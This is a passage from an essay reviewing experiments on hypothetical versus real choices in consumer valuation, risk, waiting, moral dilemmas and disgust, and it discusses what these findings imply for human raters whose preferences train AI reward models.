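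Studies appear to disagree about which question formats produce smaller gaps between hypothetical and real values. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps when people chose among given answers than when they named an amount or bid in an auction. Penn and Hu also found smaller gaps in choice experiments. Kanya and colleagues found that the average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 5.10 for open questions, 3.08 for yes-or-no questions and 1.15 for referendum votes. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that choice experiments and similar indirect methods overstate real values by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions do, contrary to what most marketing textbooks advise.

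Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Their results could both hold if people find it easier to accept or reject a price than to produce one, and if long series of choices between products introduce other errors. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that participants may make the first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, or may notice which product is cheaper without considering whether either is worth the money. Those possibilities matter for raters, who also work through long series of comparisons.

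Findings on students also differ. Students overstate what they would pay more than other adults do in Murphy and colleagues' data, less in Schmidt and Bijmolt's, and about as much in Penn and Hu's. Murphy and colleagues note that all their student samples came from laboratories, so they could not tell whether the people or the setting caused the difference.

### Goods that make the buyer look good

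Giving money to a good cause can make a person feel generous, and so can saying that she would give it. *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods* (Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, working paper 2011, journal article 2012) uses this to explain why the gap is sometimes very large and sometimes absent. In its model, people gain from seeing themselves as moral as well as from the outcome. The gain in self-image works like w in the footbridge example. If w is large for wildlife and close to zero for dinner, hypothetical answers should overstate the value of wildlife but not of dinner.

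Researchers ran two choice experiments, one about contributions to a project of the conservation organisation WWF and the other about a restaurant voucher. In each, one group made hypothetical choices and a different group made choices with real money. The researchers then estimated marginal willingness to pay for a larger contribution or a more valuable voucher. It was significantly higher in the hypothetical group for the WWF project, but they found no gap for the voucher.

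The voucher result makes explanations such as general carelessness with imaginary money less likely, because careless people should have overstated the value of the voucher too. But the two goods differ in more than their moral appeal. People can use the voucher themselves, and they probably have a better idea of what a restaurant meal is worth to them than of what a contribution to WWF achieves. An experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2010), which Haghani and colleagues describe, showed no significant gap for a private good and a larger one for planting trees in public places, but it has the same limitation.

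In an earlier experiment, reported in *Self Image and Choice Experiments*, Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman (2003) looked at the order of the choices. They asked people about two WWF campaigns in three settings. Willingness to pay was highest for hypothetical choices, lower for real choices made after hypothetical ones, and lowest for real choices made straight away. They explain this by saying that people also like to see themselves as honest and consistent. Someone who has just said she would give generously can keep that view of herself by giving more than she otherwise would.

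If so, experiments that ask the same people both questions will understate the gap for good causes. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods, where the ratio was about 9% higher when the same people answered both. They suggest that seeing both versions draws attention to the contrast between them. Perhaps people care less about consistency when they are buying a product than when they have promised to help a good cause.

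Self-image also seems to affect what people report about their daily lives. *Good girl-bad boy*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, found clear signs of this in a ten-country survey of households' environmental behaviour. A rater might likewise enjoy picking the more caring of two replies, since she gives up nothing by doing so, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When the real choice is also an experiment

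These meta-analyses calculate every ratio as if the real payment were the true value, an assumption that Murphy and colleagues state openly. But the people who pay are also in an experiment and may want to look good. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter conclude from their model and results that even people who gave real money to WWF gave more than they would have outside the experiment.

Suppose a participant would ordinarily give $4 to wildlife, gives $7 of real money when a researcher asks her to choose, and would have said $14 if no money had been involved. The experiment would show a ratio of 2, but the hypothetical figure is 3.5 times what she would ordinarily give. In Crane's report, Wuyang Hu, who co-wrote the largest meta-analysis, similarly takes the "real" spending "with a grain of salt" and thinks the twofold gap may be an underestimate.

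In environmental choice experiments, participants mostly pay with money they have just received from the researchers, as Haghani and colleagues note. They may part with it more easily than with their own savings, which would raise real payments and hide part of the gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt checked this for consumer goods. Experiments that gave people money to bid with had ratios of hypothetical to real payments about 10% higher than the rest. Schmidt and Bijmolt had expected lower ratios, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect in the expected direction. It is also weak evidence about donations, which people may find easier to make with someone else's money.

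Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay was about 20% higher in studies where participants had trained for the real task, for instance in mock auctions. Untrained participants may bid more than the good is worth to them because they don't fully understand the rules, which would make the gap look too small. The studies also differ in other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

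To settle such questions, researchers would need to observe people who spend their own money without knowing they are being studied. *Hypothetical bias, choice experiments and willingness to pay*, a review of attempts to measure and correct the gap, concludes that the shortage of such evidence is a major barrier to establishing whether hypothetical answers are too high or too low.

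## Which part of a choice is distorted

The ratios of hypothetical to real payment are mostly for whole goods, such as a mug or a protected rainforest. A rater seldom has to judge how much she wants something, because she can say which of two answers is better without wanting either. Someone who overstates how often she would buy salmon may still correctly report that she prefers the redder fillet.

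If participants in a choice experiment can also pick "none of these", researchers can check the two judgments separately. Refusals show how much people want the product at all, and the other choices show how they weigh its features.

### A constant, weights and a scale

Suppose a shopper can buy salmon fillet A, buy fillet B or keep her money. A simple choice model gives each fillet a value:

V = c + (w₁ × redness) − (w₂ × price)

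The constant, c, is what she gains from taking either fillet home, whatever its colour and price. The weights, w₁ and w₂, are how much she cares about each feature. If keeping her money has a value of zero, the probability that she picks A is

P(A) = exp(sV_A) / (exp(sV_A) + exp(sV_B) + 1)

where s is the scale, which is lower when her choices are more random.

Suppose that in a survey A is worth 1 to her, B is worth 0, and the scale is 1. She picks A 58% of the time, B 21% and neither 21%. In a shop, where she has the rest of the week's food to pay for, c might be lower by 1. She would then pick A 42% of the time, B 16% and neither 42%. The survey overstates her demand for salmon, because she buys a fillet 79% of the time in the survey and 58% in the shop. But when she buys one, she picks A 73% of the time in both settings.

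Setting V to zero gives the total willingness to pay for a fillet, (c + w₁ × redness)/w₂. The marginal willingness to pay for one more step of redness is w₁/w₂. An inflated constant c therefore raises the total but does not change the marginal amount.

The scale affects neither, but it complicates the analysis because researchers can estimate only the products sw₁ and sw₂ from choices. If both products are half as large in one group as in another, the first group probably cares about the same things but chooses less consistently. Researchers therefore compare ratios of weights, or correct for scale before comparing the weights themselves.

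### Steaks, salmon and a public good

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are choice experiments incentive compatible?* (2004), Lusk and Schroeder asked people to choose between beef steaks of different quality. In the real version, participants received money, one of their choices became binding, and they had to pay for a steak if that choice was a purchase. Hypothetical choices overstated the probability of buying a steak, and so the total willingness to pay for one. Marginal willingness to pay for better quality generally did not differ significantly between the two versions. But only 37 people made the hypothetical choices and 67 the real ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

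In *None-Of-These Bias in Hypothetical Choice Experiments*, Alfnes and Steine had the same people make real and imaginary choices. On four evenings in February 2004, 114 Norwegians walked past boxes of ice, each holding two packs of salmon that differed in colour and price. At each box they marked the pack they wanted to buy, or "none of these". They made ten real choices, then ten imaginary ones from photographs, then ten more real ones. At the end, each participant drew a box at random and had to buy whatever they had marked there, paying from the 300 kroner they received for coming.

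Participants refused both packs in 36% of the second set of real choices, but in only 18% of the choices from photographs. Nine people refused at least 18 of the 20 real pairs and none of the photographed ones. The researchers estimated the following values, in kroner per kilogram:

| Colour of the fillet | Real choices | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Palest | 29 | 66 |
| Pale | 116 | 166 |
| Medium | 142 | 195 |
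| Red | 157 | 213 |
| Deep red | 158 | 213 |

The total value of a red fillet was 35% higher with photographs than in the real choices. But the extra value of a red fillet over a pale one was 41 kroner in the real choices and 47 with photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. In both settings, participants were less likely to pick a pack at the lowest price, 24 kroner, than at 30.

The table leaves out people who refused everything in a given setting. With everyone included, the same model's estimate for a red fillet is 142 kroner in real choices and 204 with photographs, which is 44% higher.

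The experiment gives stronger evidence that the constant is inflated than that the weights are unchanged. The model behind the table assumes that colour has the same weight in both settings, so the 41 and 47 kroner differ only because the weight of price differs. Alfnes and Steine tested whether the weights could be the same in both settings, using three versions of the sample, and rejected this in one of them. They also point out that people who have just made real choices may approach hypothetical ones in the same way, which would hide a difference between the settings.

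Some of the real refusals may also come from the setting. A person who came for the 300 kroner might not have wanted to carry fish home that evening but would buy salmon on another day. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) left out the option to refuse because they worried that some participants would just try to keep the money instead of choosing food. If the setting did cause some of the refusals, the salmon experiment exaggerates how far hypothetical choices overstate ordinary demand.

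*Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment* (Ready, Champ and Lawton, 2010) reports a larger gap. Willingness to pay for a public good was three times as high in hypothetical choices as in choices that required payment. Haghani and colleagues add that the participants were students, and that the share who chose to pay for anything at all was also about three times as high in the hypothetical choices. Since the two ratios are so close, most of the overstatement was probably about whether people would pay at all.

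Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the studies they reviewed. Hypothetical choices often overstated total willingness to pay and the share of people who would take up an offer, while the trade-offs between features held up once researchers had corrected for scale. This also fits Arrow and colleagues' observation that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. One likely reason is that a survey shows people everything they need to compare two fillets, but very little of what else they could do with the money.

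### When the weights change too

Other experiments give less support to the idea that trade-offs stay the same when payment is hypothetical. Aoki and Akai list seven earlier choice experiments on food that compared marginal willingness to pay with and without real payment. Six found a gap for at least one feature, such as whether tomatoes were organic, tea was fair-trade or bread contained cricket flour. The seventh, by Lusk and Schroeder, found no gap.

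Some of these gaps would not affect a rater's choices. Suppose a shopper gives a weight of 2 to organic tomatoes, 1 to local ones and 0.5 to each dollar of the price. She will pay up to $4 extra for organic and $2 extra for local. If she halves the weight of price when the money is imaginary, those amounts double to $8 and $4, but organic still counts for twice as much as local. Raters don't see prices, so their choices depend on the relative weights of the other features.

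The gap between hypothetical and real willingness to pay can differ across a product's attributes. In an experiment on apples, Moser, Raffaelli and Notaro (2013) found a gap for organic growing, appearance and origin, but none for a reduced effect on the climate. If people had only been less attentive to price in the hypothetical choices, their willingness to pay should have risen for all four.

Alfnes and Steine describe a similar problem with Norwegian beef. People placed a much higher premium on domestic over imported beef in a hypothetical choice experiment than in an auction with real money. Most of those surveyed strongly supported the country's policy of protecting small farms, and the hypothetical experiment let them express that support without paying for it. Their answers may have reflected their views on farm policy more than what they would buy. Similarly, a rater could choose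 the kind of answer she thinks AI models ought to give people, even if she would want a different one herself.

*Consumer reaction to information on food additives* (Aoki, Shen and Saijo, 2008) provides the clearest sign of changed weights. It compared choices between ham sandwiches made with and without sodium nitrite, a preservative. At Osaka University, 117 people chose between the two six times, paying 50 or 80 yen each time and eating the one they had chosen. At railway stations around Osaka, 445 others chose from pictures and received a bottle of juice for their time.

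After three rounds, the researchers told all the participants that sodium nitrite prevents a rare but dangerous form of food poisoning and gives ham its characteristic flavour. They also said that it may form substances linked to cancer, although the amounts in ham on sale were far below the legal limit. Participants who were eating the sandwiches were then willing to pay less than before for ham without the additive, while those looking at pictures were willing to pay more. When participants gave the reasons for their choices, flavour seemed to matter more to the first group and health risk more to the second.

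An inflated constant could not produce this result, because everyone had to choose one of the two sandwiches. A change of scale alone could not produce it either, because it would not make the same information shift choices in opposite directions. If the reasons people gave are accurate, imagining the choice led them to give less weight to a feature they would notice at once and more to one they would probably never notice.

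But the groups differed in more than payment. One was recruited through the university, and the other from passers-by at stations. The first group had also eaten three of the sandwiches before hearing about flavour, so they knew how the additive affected the taste, or at least what one kind of ham tasted like. The experiment therefore shows that weights can differ between an imagined meal and a real one, but not how much of the difference comes from payment, tasting or the people recruited.

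Aoki and Akai's experiment found no such shift. People chose between mandarin oranges that differed in price and in the carbon emissions from growing and transporting them. In the real version, 104 participants bought an orange in each of 12 rounds and were willing to pay 0.53 yen for each gram of carbon avoided. The figure was 0.52 among 212 people who made hypothetical choices in the same laboratory and 0.54 among 500 who made them online. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter's theory of self-image would predict a higher figure in the hypothetical choices, since caring about the climate is a way to look good. The estimate from real purchases is too imprecise to exclude a moderate gap, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.70.

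Haghani and colleagues see more agreement about scale, which often differs between hypothetical and real choices, though not always in the same direction. Hypothetical votes on the baseball ticket stubs were noisier than real ones, but in the salmon experiment the hypothetical choices were somewhat more consistent, with an estimated scale about 1.2 times that of the real ones. People notice much in an actual piece of fish that a photograph leaves out, and any influence the model omits looks like randomness.

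Payment does not always make people choose more accurately either. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Luchini and Watson (2014) in which participants chose between laboratory goods with known cash values. Many failed to choose the option that would earn them the most, and paying them real money did little to improve their choices.

There is still little evidence on any of the three parts, considering how widely the method is used. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues found that only 2.7% of publications on choice experiments mentioned hypothetical bias or external validity in the title, abstract or keywords.

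### Two answers about a painkiller

The same model can describe a rater's choice. Suppose she compares two answers to the question about taking a painkiller with blood-pressure medicine. Answer A scores 2 for reassuring tone and 1 for accuracy. Answer B scores 1 for tone and 2 for accuracy. If she gives tone a weight of 1.0 and accuracy a weight of 0.6, the values are

V_A = c + (1.0 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = c + 2.6

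V_B = c + (1.0 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) = c + 2.2

She has to choose one of them, so only the difference between the values matters, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a scale of 1 and a difference of 0.4, she prefers A 60% of the time. If she feels more generous towards AI answers because she doesn't have to rely on them, the constant c goes up for both and she still picks A 60% of the time.

If the scale halves, perhaps because she is skimming, the probability falls to 55%. A is still the more likely choice, but the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to be equally sure of that. A group in which half the raters followed these weights and the other half guessed would also choose A about 55% of the time, so the developer cannot tell from this percentage alone which has happened.

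A lower scale also shrinks the differences in reward that a reward model learns. If it halves them all, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the penalty for drifting from the original model doubles relative to the reward. The developer can correct for this by reducing the penalty. Correction is harder when raters are noisier on some topics than on others, because a small difference in reward may then mean either that two answers are about equally good or that the raters didn't read them closely.

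Now suppose the rater would care more about accuracy if she had to take the pills, with weights of 0.6 for tone and 1.0 for accuracy. V_A becomes c + 2.2 and V_B becomes c + 2.6, so the order reverses and she prefers A only 40% of the time. Collecting more of the original comparisons would only make the developer more confident that A is better.

### Why single ratings are more exposed

Many ratings concern one answer at a time. A user clicks a thumbs-up, or a rater scores how harmful a response is. The constant then stays in the equation:

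P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sV))

Suppose c is −2, so A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.2. The table shows how each distortion, applied alone to these values, changes the comparison and the separate ratings.

| Change | A preferred to B | Thumbs-up for A | Thumbs-up for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Constant rises by 1 | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Scale halves | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Weights of tone and accuracy swap | 40% | 55% | 65% |

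A developer who wants at least three-quarters of answers to earn a thumbs-up would reject both A and B in the first row and accept both in the second, although the answers are the same. Harm scores have a similar problem if a developer releases a model when raters mark a small enough share of its responses as harmful. A rater who will never suffer the harm may mark too few responses, or too many if being strict has no downside for her. In both cases the share is wrong even if she ranks the responses correctly.

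A shift in the constant matters less when developers use single ratings only to rank answers, because it doesn't change their order. But it can make the order harder to detect. When the constant rises by 1, the gap between A and B shrinks from about 10 percentage points to about 6, because both move closer to 100%.

Comparisons protect less against hypothetical bias if the rater can press a third button for "neither is good enough", because the constant inflation affects how often she presses it, as with the salmon. The inflation also cancels only if it is the same for both answers. If a rater enjoys approving of kindness, she will add more to the kinder answer, which gives kindness more weight and can reverse a comparison.

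### How to test this on raters

The people in these experiments were choosing steaks, fish and sandwiches, so applying the results to AI answers is an inference from the model. In the model, a general inflation of approval cancels out algebraically when two answers are compared, but changed weights can still distort the comparison. Whether raters' weights change when they have to use an answer is an empirical question, and the evidence from the food experiments is mixed.

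To find out which part of a choice is distorted, researchers could randomly divide raters into two groups and show both the same pairs of answers, for instance about how to fill in a tax form, written so that accuracy and tone vary independently. One group would only choose the answer they preferred in each pair. The other group would also choose, but at the end each rater would draw one of her pairs at random, fill in a form using only the answer she had preferred, and earn money for every correct line.

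Raters in both groups should also be able to refuse both answers. In the group with consequences, a rater who refused would have to work from the official instructions, which might take her ten minutes longer. The researchers could then estimate how the constant, the scale and the ratio of the weights differ between the groups. A higher constant in the group without consequences would cast doubt on thumbs-up data but not on comparisons. If accuracy counted for more relative to tone in the group with consequences, ordinary comparisons would give accuracy too little weight.

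A complete swap of the weights would be easy to detect. On a pair like A and B, about 100 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 40%. If the weight of accuracy rose only from 0.6 to 0.8, the share preferring A would fall from 60% to 55%, and the researchers would need about 1,600 raters in each group for the same chance. They would need fewer raters if each one judged many pairs.

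The incentive would have to suit the question. Money for correct lines rewards accuracy but gives a rater no reason to value reassurance, which a worried patient might reasonably want. For medical or emotional questions, researchers might do better to recruit people who already have the problem and let them keep only the answer they choose. Those people would have a stake in both tone and accuracy, but the comparison group would need to have the same problem and know that they will receive neither answer.

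## Risk, waiting, harm and disgust: experiments beyond buying

Economists and psychologists have also compared real and imagined choices about how much to risk, how long to wait for money, and whether to hurt someone else for one's own benefit. The gap between real and imagined choices is large in some cases, too small to detect in others, and sometimes runs in the opposite direction from the gap in shopping.

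### Ten pairs of lotteries

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave participants a list of ten choices between a safer lottery, A, and a riskier one, B. Lottery A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each lottery had a 10% chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth.

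When the chance is 40%, A pays $1.76 on average and B pays $1.60. At 50%, A pays $1.80 and B about $1.98. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore choose A four times and then switch to B. Anyone who chooses A more often accepts a lower average payoff to avoid the risk of getting only 10 cents, so the number of safe choices measures how much she dislikes risk.

The researchers drew one pair at random for each participant and played the chosen lottery for cash. They then multiplied all the prizes by 20, or in a few sessions by 50 or 90. At 90 times, lottery A paid $180 or $144 and lottery B paid $346.50 or $9. Some participants made the high-stakes choices for imaginary money, some for real money, and many for imaginary money first and then for real money.

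| Prizes multiplied by | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the prizes grew when the money was real, but hardly changed when it was imaginary. Of the 93 people who made both kinds of choice at 20 times the original prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less cautious. Only 19 people played for 50 times the original prizes and 18 for 90 times, but they became strikingly more cautious. Six of the 18 refused B until its higher prize was certain. In the ninth pair, each of these six gave up about $136 in expected winnings to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9.

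The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended hypothetical questions in 1979 on the grounds that people can often tell what they would do if a choice were real. Holt and Laury's participants could not tell this for large sums, and their error could have misled a theorist as well as a forecaster. A common model of risk gives a sum of money x the value

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. If every prize is 20 times as large, the values of both lotteries change by the same factor, 20^(1−r), so people should make the same choices as before. The imaginary choices fitted this model and the real ones contradicted it.

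### The order of the choices

Everyone who chose between large real prizes had already worked through the list with small ones. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, a comment on the experiment, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that this experience might have made people more cautious, whatever the size of the prizes. They gave 123 students the original list and then one with prizes ten times as large. Another 55 students saw only the second list.

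They estimated an average r of 0.37 for the small prizes, 0.57 for the large prizes alone, and 0.74 for the large prizes when students had seen the small ones first. Someone with an r of 0.37 would accept about $33 for certain instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. At 0.57 she would accept about $20, and at 0.74 only about $7. Larger prizes made people more cautious, but a little under half of the apparent increase came from the order of the tasks.

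Harrison and colleagues used only real money, so their experiment could not show whether order also explained the difference between real and imaginary prizes. Holt and Laury, in a 2005 reply also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this by giving each of 168 University of Virginia students the list only once. Students offered small real prizes made an average of 5.7 safe choices, and those offered prizes 20 times as large made 6.7. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. The increase was statistically significant only for real money.

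The gap was therefore close to zero for prizes under $4 and about one choice in ten for prizes of up to $77. The experiment had only 36 students in each imaginary condition, so it could have missed a slight increase in caution among them. But no student had seen the list before, so order cannot explain why real prizes had so much more effect than imaginary ones.

### Money now or money later

Researchers study patience with similar lists of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Bickel, Pitcock and colleagues (2009), in *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions*, had the same people make such choices about a real $100, an imaginary $100 and an imaginary loss of $100. The researchers found no significant difference between the three conditions in how quickly money lost value with delay.

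Most earlier comparisons had also found no difference, but Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) note in a working paper that these were mostly laboratory experiments with 6 to 60 people. Experiments that small can easily miss a moderate gap. The published version, *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2022), uses data from 2,038 people: students in Seville, households in northern Nigeria and two groups of British people online. The researchers randomly assigned each person to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or no payment.

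In Seville, for instance, participants chose ten times between €10 today and a sum of €10 to €16 in a month. They then made the same ten choices with a wait of one month for the smaller sum and seven months for the larger. From answers like these, the researchers estimated two parts of impatience. In their model, a sum V that arrives after t months is worth

β × δ^t × V

today. The factor δ reduces its value a little for each month of waiting, and β reduces the value of anything that does not arrive at once. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 0.95. Then €12 in a month is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 12, or €9.12, so this person takes €10 today. But she would choose €12 in two months over €10 in one month, because β then applies to both sums and €12 loses only 5% of its value in the extra month.

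Brañas-Garza and colleagues expected payment to matter most for β. Taking real money today spares people the trouble of collecting it later and the worry that it might never come, while imaginary money involves neither. Yet they found little difference in β, δ, or the number of times people chose to wait, and could rule out an effect larger than 0.18 standard deviations on any of their measures. The one-in-ten chance of payment also made little difference.

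The Nigerian results are weaker evidence than the sample of 721 suggests. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that 65% of participants took the earlier money all ten times when choosing between today and next month, and 80% did so when the delay was longer. When most people give the same answers throughout, the choices can't show much about the effect of payment. For the longer delay, imaginary choices in Nigeria also varied more than real ones, so an equally precise average would require a sample almost 50% larger. The students in Seville showed no such increase in variability.

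The sums were also small, at no more than €16 in Seville and less than $2 in Nigeria. Imaginary and real lotteries gave similar results with small sums too. These experiments therefore support using hypothetical questions about waiting for modest sums, but they are less informative about how someone decides when to draw a pension.

### Another person's pain

When moral choices are imaginary, people may also answer in ways that make them look good. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues tested this in *What we say and what we do* (2012) with a task called Pain versus Gain. Participants could make money by letting another person suffer electric shocks, or give up some of it to spare that person. Some made the choice for real, and others only imagined it.

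In *What we say and what we do*, people were significantly more likely to inflict harm for money when the choice was real. The researchers also asked a separate group to guess how real stakes would change people's behaviour. They expected this group to assume, wrongly, that people would be more careful not to cause harm if the harm were real. The researchers concluded that people are poor judges of how they and others will behave in such a situation.

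The gap shrank as the researchers told participants more about the imaginary situation. CBSU's *What we say and what we do* (2012), a summary from the Cambridge brain research unit where several of the researchers worked, attributes this to participants having less to fill in for themselves. If someone asks whether you would hurt a stranger for money, you may just think of the rule against it. Once they describe the money and the shocks, the question becomes how much of one you would accept for the other.

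Self-image is another possible explanation, because people can refuse imaginary money and feel decent without giving anything up. But self-image cannot easily explain the results of *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2011). Students took a mathematics test on a computer that let them cheat by pressing a key to reveal the answers. Another group only predicted what they would do. The students who took the test cheated less than the other group expected to, and showed more signs of physical arousal, such as a faster heartbeat. The researchers think that these feelings held the students back and that people left them out when they predicted their own behaviour.

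The two experiments differ in what people stood to gain, whom they would harm and how. The money may have tempted people more than they expected in FeldmanHall and colleagues' task, while nervousness may have been the stronger feeling on the test. So imagined moral choices can be too generous or too pessimistic, and neither experiment supports a general correction.

### Mice, bonuses and runaway trolleys

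In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Psychologists have used the problem for decades, even though they can never test people's answers against real behavior. In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues came closer to such a test by using mice. Each participant saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, and was told that the five would get a painful electric shock unless she pressed a button to send it to the other cage. No mouse got a shock, but participants learned this only afterwards.

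A separate group of 83 people imagined the same situation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, they were twice as likely to leave the button alone as people who faced the cages. People making the real choice were therefore more willing to harm one animal to spare five, which some moral theories count as better and others as worse.

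The answers also failed to predict who would press it. People who usually judge actions by their results were more likely to say they would divert the imaginary shock, but this way of reasoning had no detectable connection with what people did in the laboratory. For forecasting individual behaviour, this is a more serious problem than a shift in the average, which a researcher could correct if she knew its size.

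In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with money. Each of 301 online participants saw 15 dilemmas in which a trolley was about to destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. Pulling a lever would send it to a side track, where it might destroy more bonuses, fewer or the same number. Dickinson then drew groups and dilemmas at random and carried out one person's choice in each group, so other participants really could lose $1. All the participants had answered ordinary life-and-death trolley questions four to five years earlier.

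Those old answers predicted some of the new choices. People who had consistently chosen to save the most lives were more likely to save the most bonuses, and people who had let more die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed the same way. The second result depends on very few people, since only 14 of the 301 ever left the lever alone when that meant losing more bonuses. About 87% saved as many bonuses as possible in every dilemma that had money on both tracks.

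Other predictors of choices in the earlier study did not predict choices about the bonuses in the same way. Participants with darker personality traits, such as sadism, had made more of the choices that Dickinson classed as immoral in the earlier study, but these traits did not predict immoral choices about the bonuses. High scorers on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer, were less likely to save the most lives in the imaginary dilemmas but more likely to save the most bonuses.

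This reversal may have little to do with whether the choice was real. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, but few would object to destroying one dollar to save five. To isolate the effect of real consequences, Dickinson would have needed another group to imagine the same dilemmas about bonuses. The study therefore does not measure the gap between hypothetical and real choices, though it does show that answers to trolley questions partly predict later behaviour. Dickinson also cites a 2025 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, in which people decided who would get painful but medically safe shocks. Answers to standard dilemmas had some power to predict those decisions too.

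### Disgust and the hot-cold empathy gap

In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices*, Kang and Camerer (2013) asked participants how much they would pay to avoid eating unpleasant foods. Participants offered more when they might really have to eat the food than when they only imagined it. They therefore understated what they would pay when the choice was imaginary, which is the opposite of overstating what they would pay for something like a mug.

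Kang and Camerer explain this with the economist George Loewenstein's "hot-cold empathy gap". People who feel calm, or "cold", tend to underestimate how strongly hunger, fear, pain or disgust will affect them in a "hot" state. For example, a shopper who has just had lunch may plan to buy only salad for the week, then fill her basket with crisps when she goes to the shop hungry.

Someone making a real choice about whether to pay to avoid eating disgusting food weighs two unpleasant feelings, disgust at the food and reluctance to part with money. If eating the food would cause her 12 units of discomfort and losing each dollar would cause 2, she should pay up to $6 to avoid it. If she only imagines the choice, and feels 4 units of disgust and 1 unit of discomfort per dollar, she will say $4. Imagining the choice has weakened both feelings, but disgust more, so her answer is too low.

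If the food were less revolting and eating it felt only as bad as 6 units, she would really pay $3, and the same imagined $4 would be too high. For a mug, the main unpleasant feeling is the loss of the money, and leaving it out raises the answer. The theory can therefore explain why hypothetical bias changes direction. (Surveys also tend to understate what people pay to save travel time, perhaps because a traffic jam is more annoying to sit in than to imagine.)

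The lotteries fit this account well. The prospect of leaving with $9 instead of $144 may cause little anxiety in an imaginary choice and a lot in a real one. The experiments on waiting fit too, since a few extra euros next month probably arouse little feeling whether the choice is real or imaginary.

The moral experiments are harder to use as evidence for this account. Researchers can say that people underestimated the temptation if they kept more money than they had imagined, or the nervousness if they cheated less. Seeing another person in pain should also be more upsetting than imagining it, which should have made Pain versus Gain participants more generous. The account can fit almost any result if researchers choose the feeling afterwards. To predict which way imagined choices will err, they need to find out beforehand which feeling people underestimate more.

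### What brain scans can show

One way to look for such feelings is to measure the body and brain. Kang, Rangel, Camus and Camerer (2011), in *Hypothetical and real choice differentially activate common valuation areas*, scanned people as they made real and imaginary decisions about buying consumer goods. In both cases, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum rose with the value a person placed on the good, but it rose more strongly when the choice was real. Kang and Camerer later found that real choices about unpleasant food also involved distinct activity in areas associated with disgust and fear.

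This makes it less likely that people use an entirely separate process to answer hypothetical questions about goods, but it does not explain why they overstate what they would pay. If stronger activity meant that people wanted the good more, they should pay more in real choices, but in most experiments they pay less. The stronger response could also reflect closer attention, since people have good reason to concentrate when they might have to pay.

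Brain scans of other choices have given different results. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012) reports that real and imaginary moral decisions involved different neural mechanisms. Participants had £20 and could spend some of it to save another person from shocks, though the blogger Neuroskeptic (2012), in *This Is Your Brain On Ethics*, calls even this choice only "mostly real". In choices about waiting for money, Bickel and colleagues found activity in similar brain areas whether the money was real or imaginary. They found no significant difference after correcting for the many comparisons in a scan, but they could have missed a small one.

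Haghani and colleagues think imaging may help explain some of the contradictory results of choice experiments. It can show that a real choice engages people differently from an imaginary one, and sometimes suggest which feeling the imaginary one lacks. But a scan can't show what a person would have chosen if the money or the food had been real, so researchers still have to offer her the real choice.

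### Raters who judge while calm

None of these experiments involved people rating AI outputs, but they suggest where ratings are most likely to mislead. Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings, $40,000, into one company's shares. One response describes the possible gains and mentions the risk, while another firmly advises against it. A rater might prefer the first response, just as if the sum were $40. Holt and Laury's participants made roughly the same imaginary choices whether the top prize was $77 or $346.50, although real prizes of that size made them more cautious. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor the same advice regardless of how much the user could lose.

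Developers could test for this by giving raters the same question with different sums and checking whether their preference for the cautious response grows as the sum increases. If it doesn't, that would be a warning sign, although finding out how much it should grow would require people with real money at stake. The research on patience gives less reason to worry about an ordinary question like whether to wait a month for a slightly better price.

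Raters could make similar misjudgments when they don't share the strong feelings of the person asking for help. A calm rater may prefer a thorough list of ten breathing exercises for someone having a panic attack, who might be able to take in only two short sentences. If a man trying to stop gambling asks for help at midnight, she may think it enough to remind him of his reasons for stopping, because she underestimates how much he wants to place a bet. Some raters do feel part of what they judge, for instance when they read graphic descriptions of violence, so their imagined choices are less detached than the word "hypothetical" suggests.

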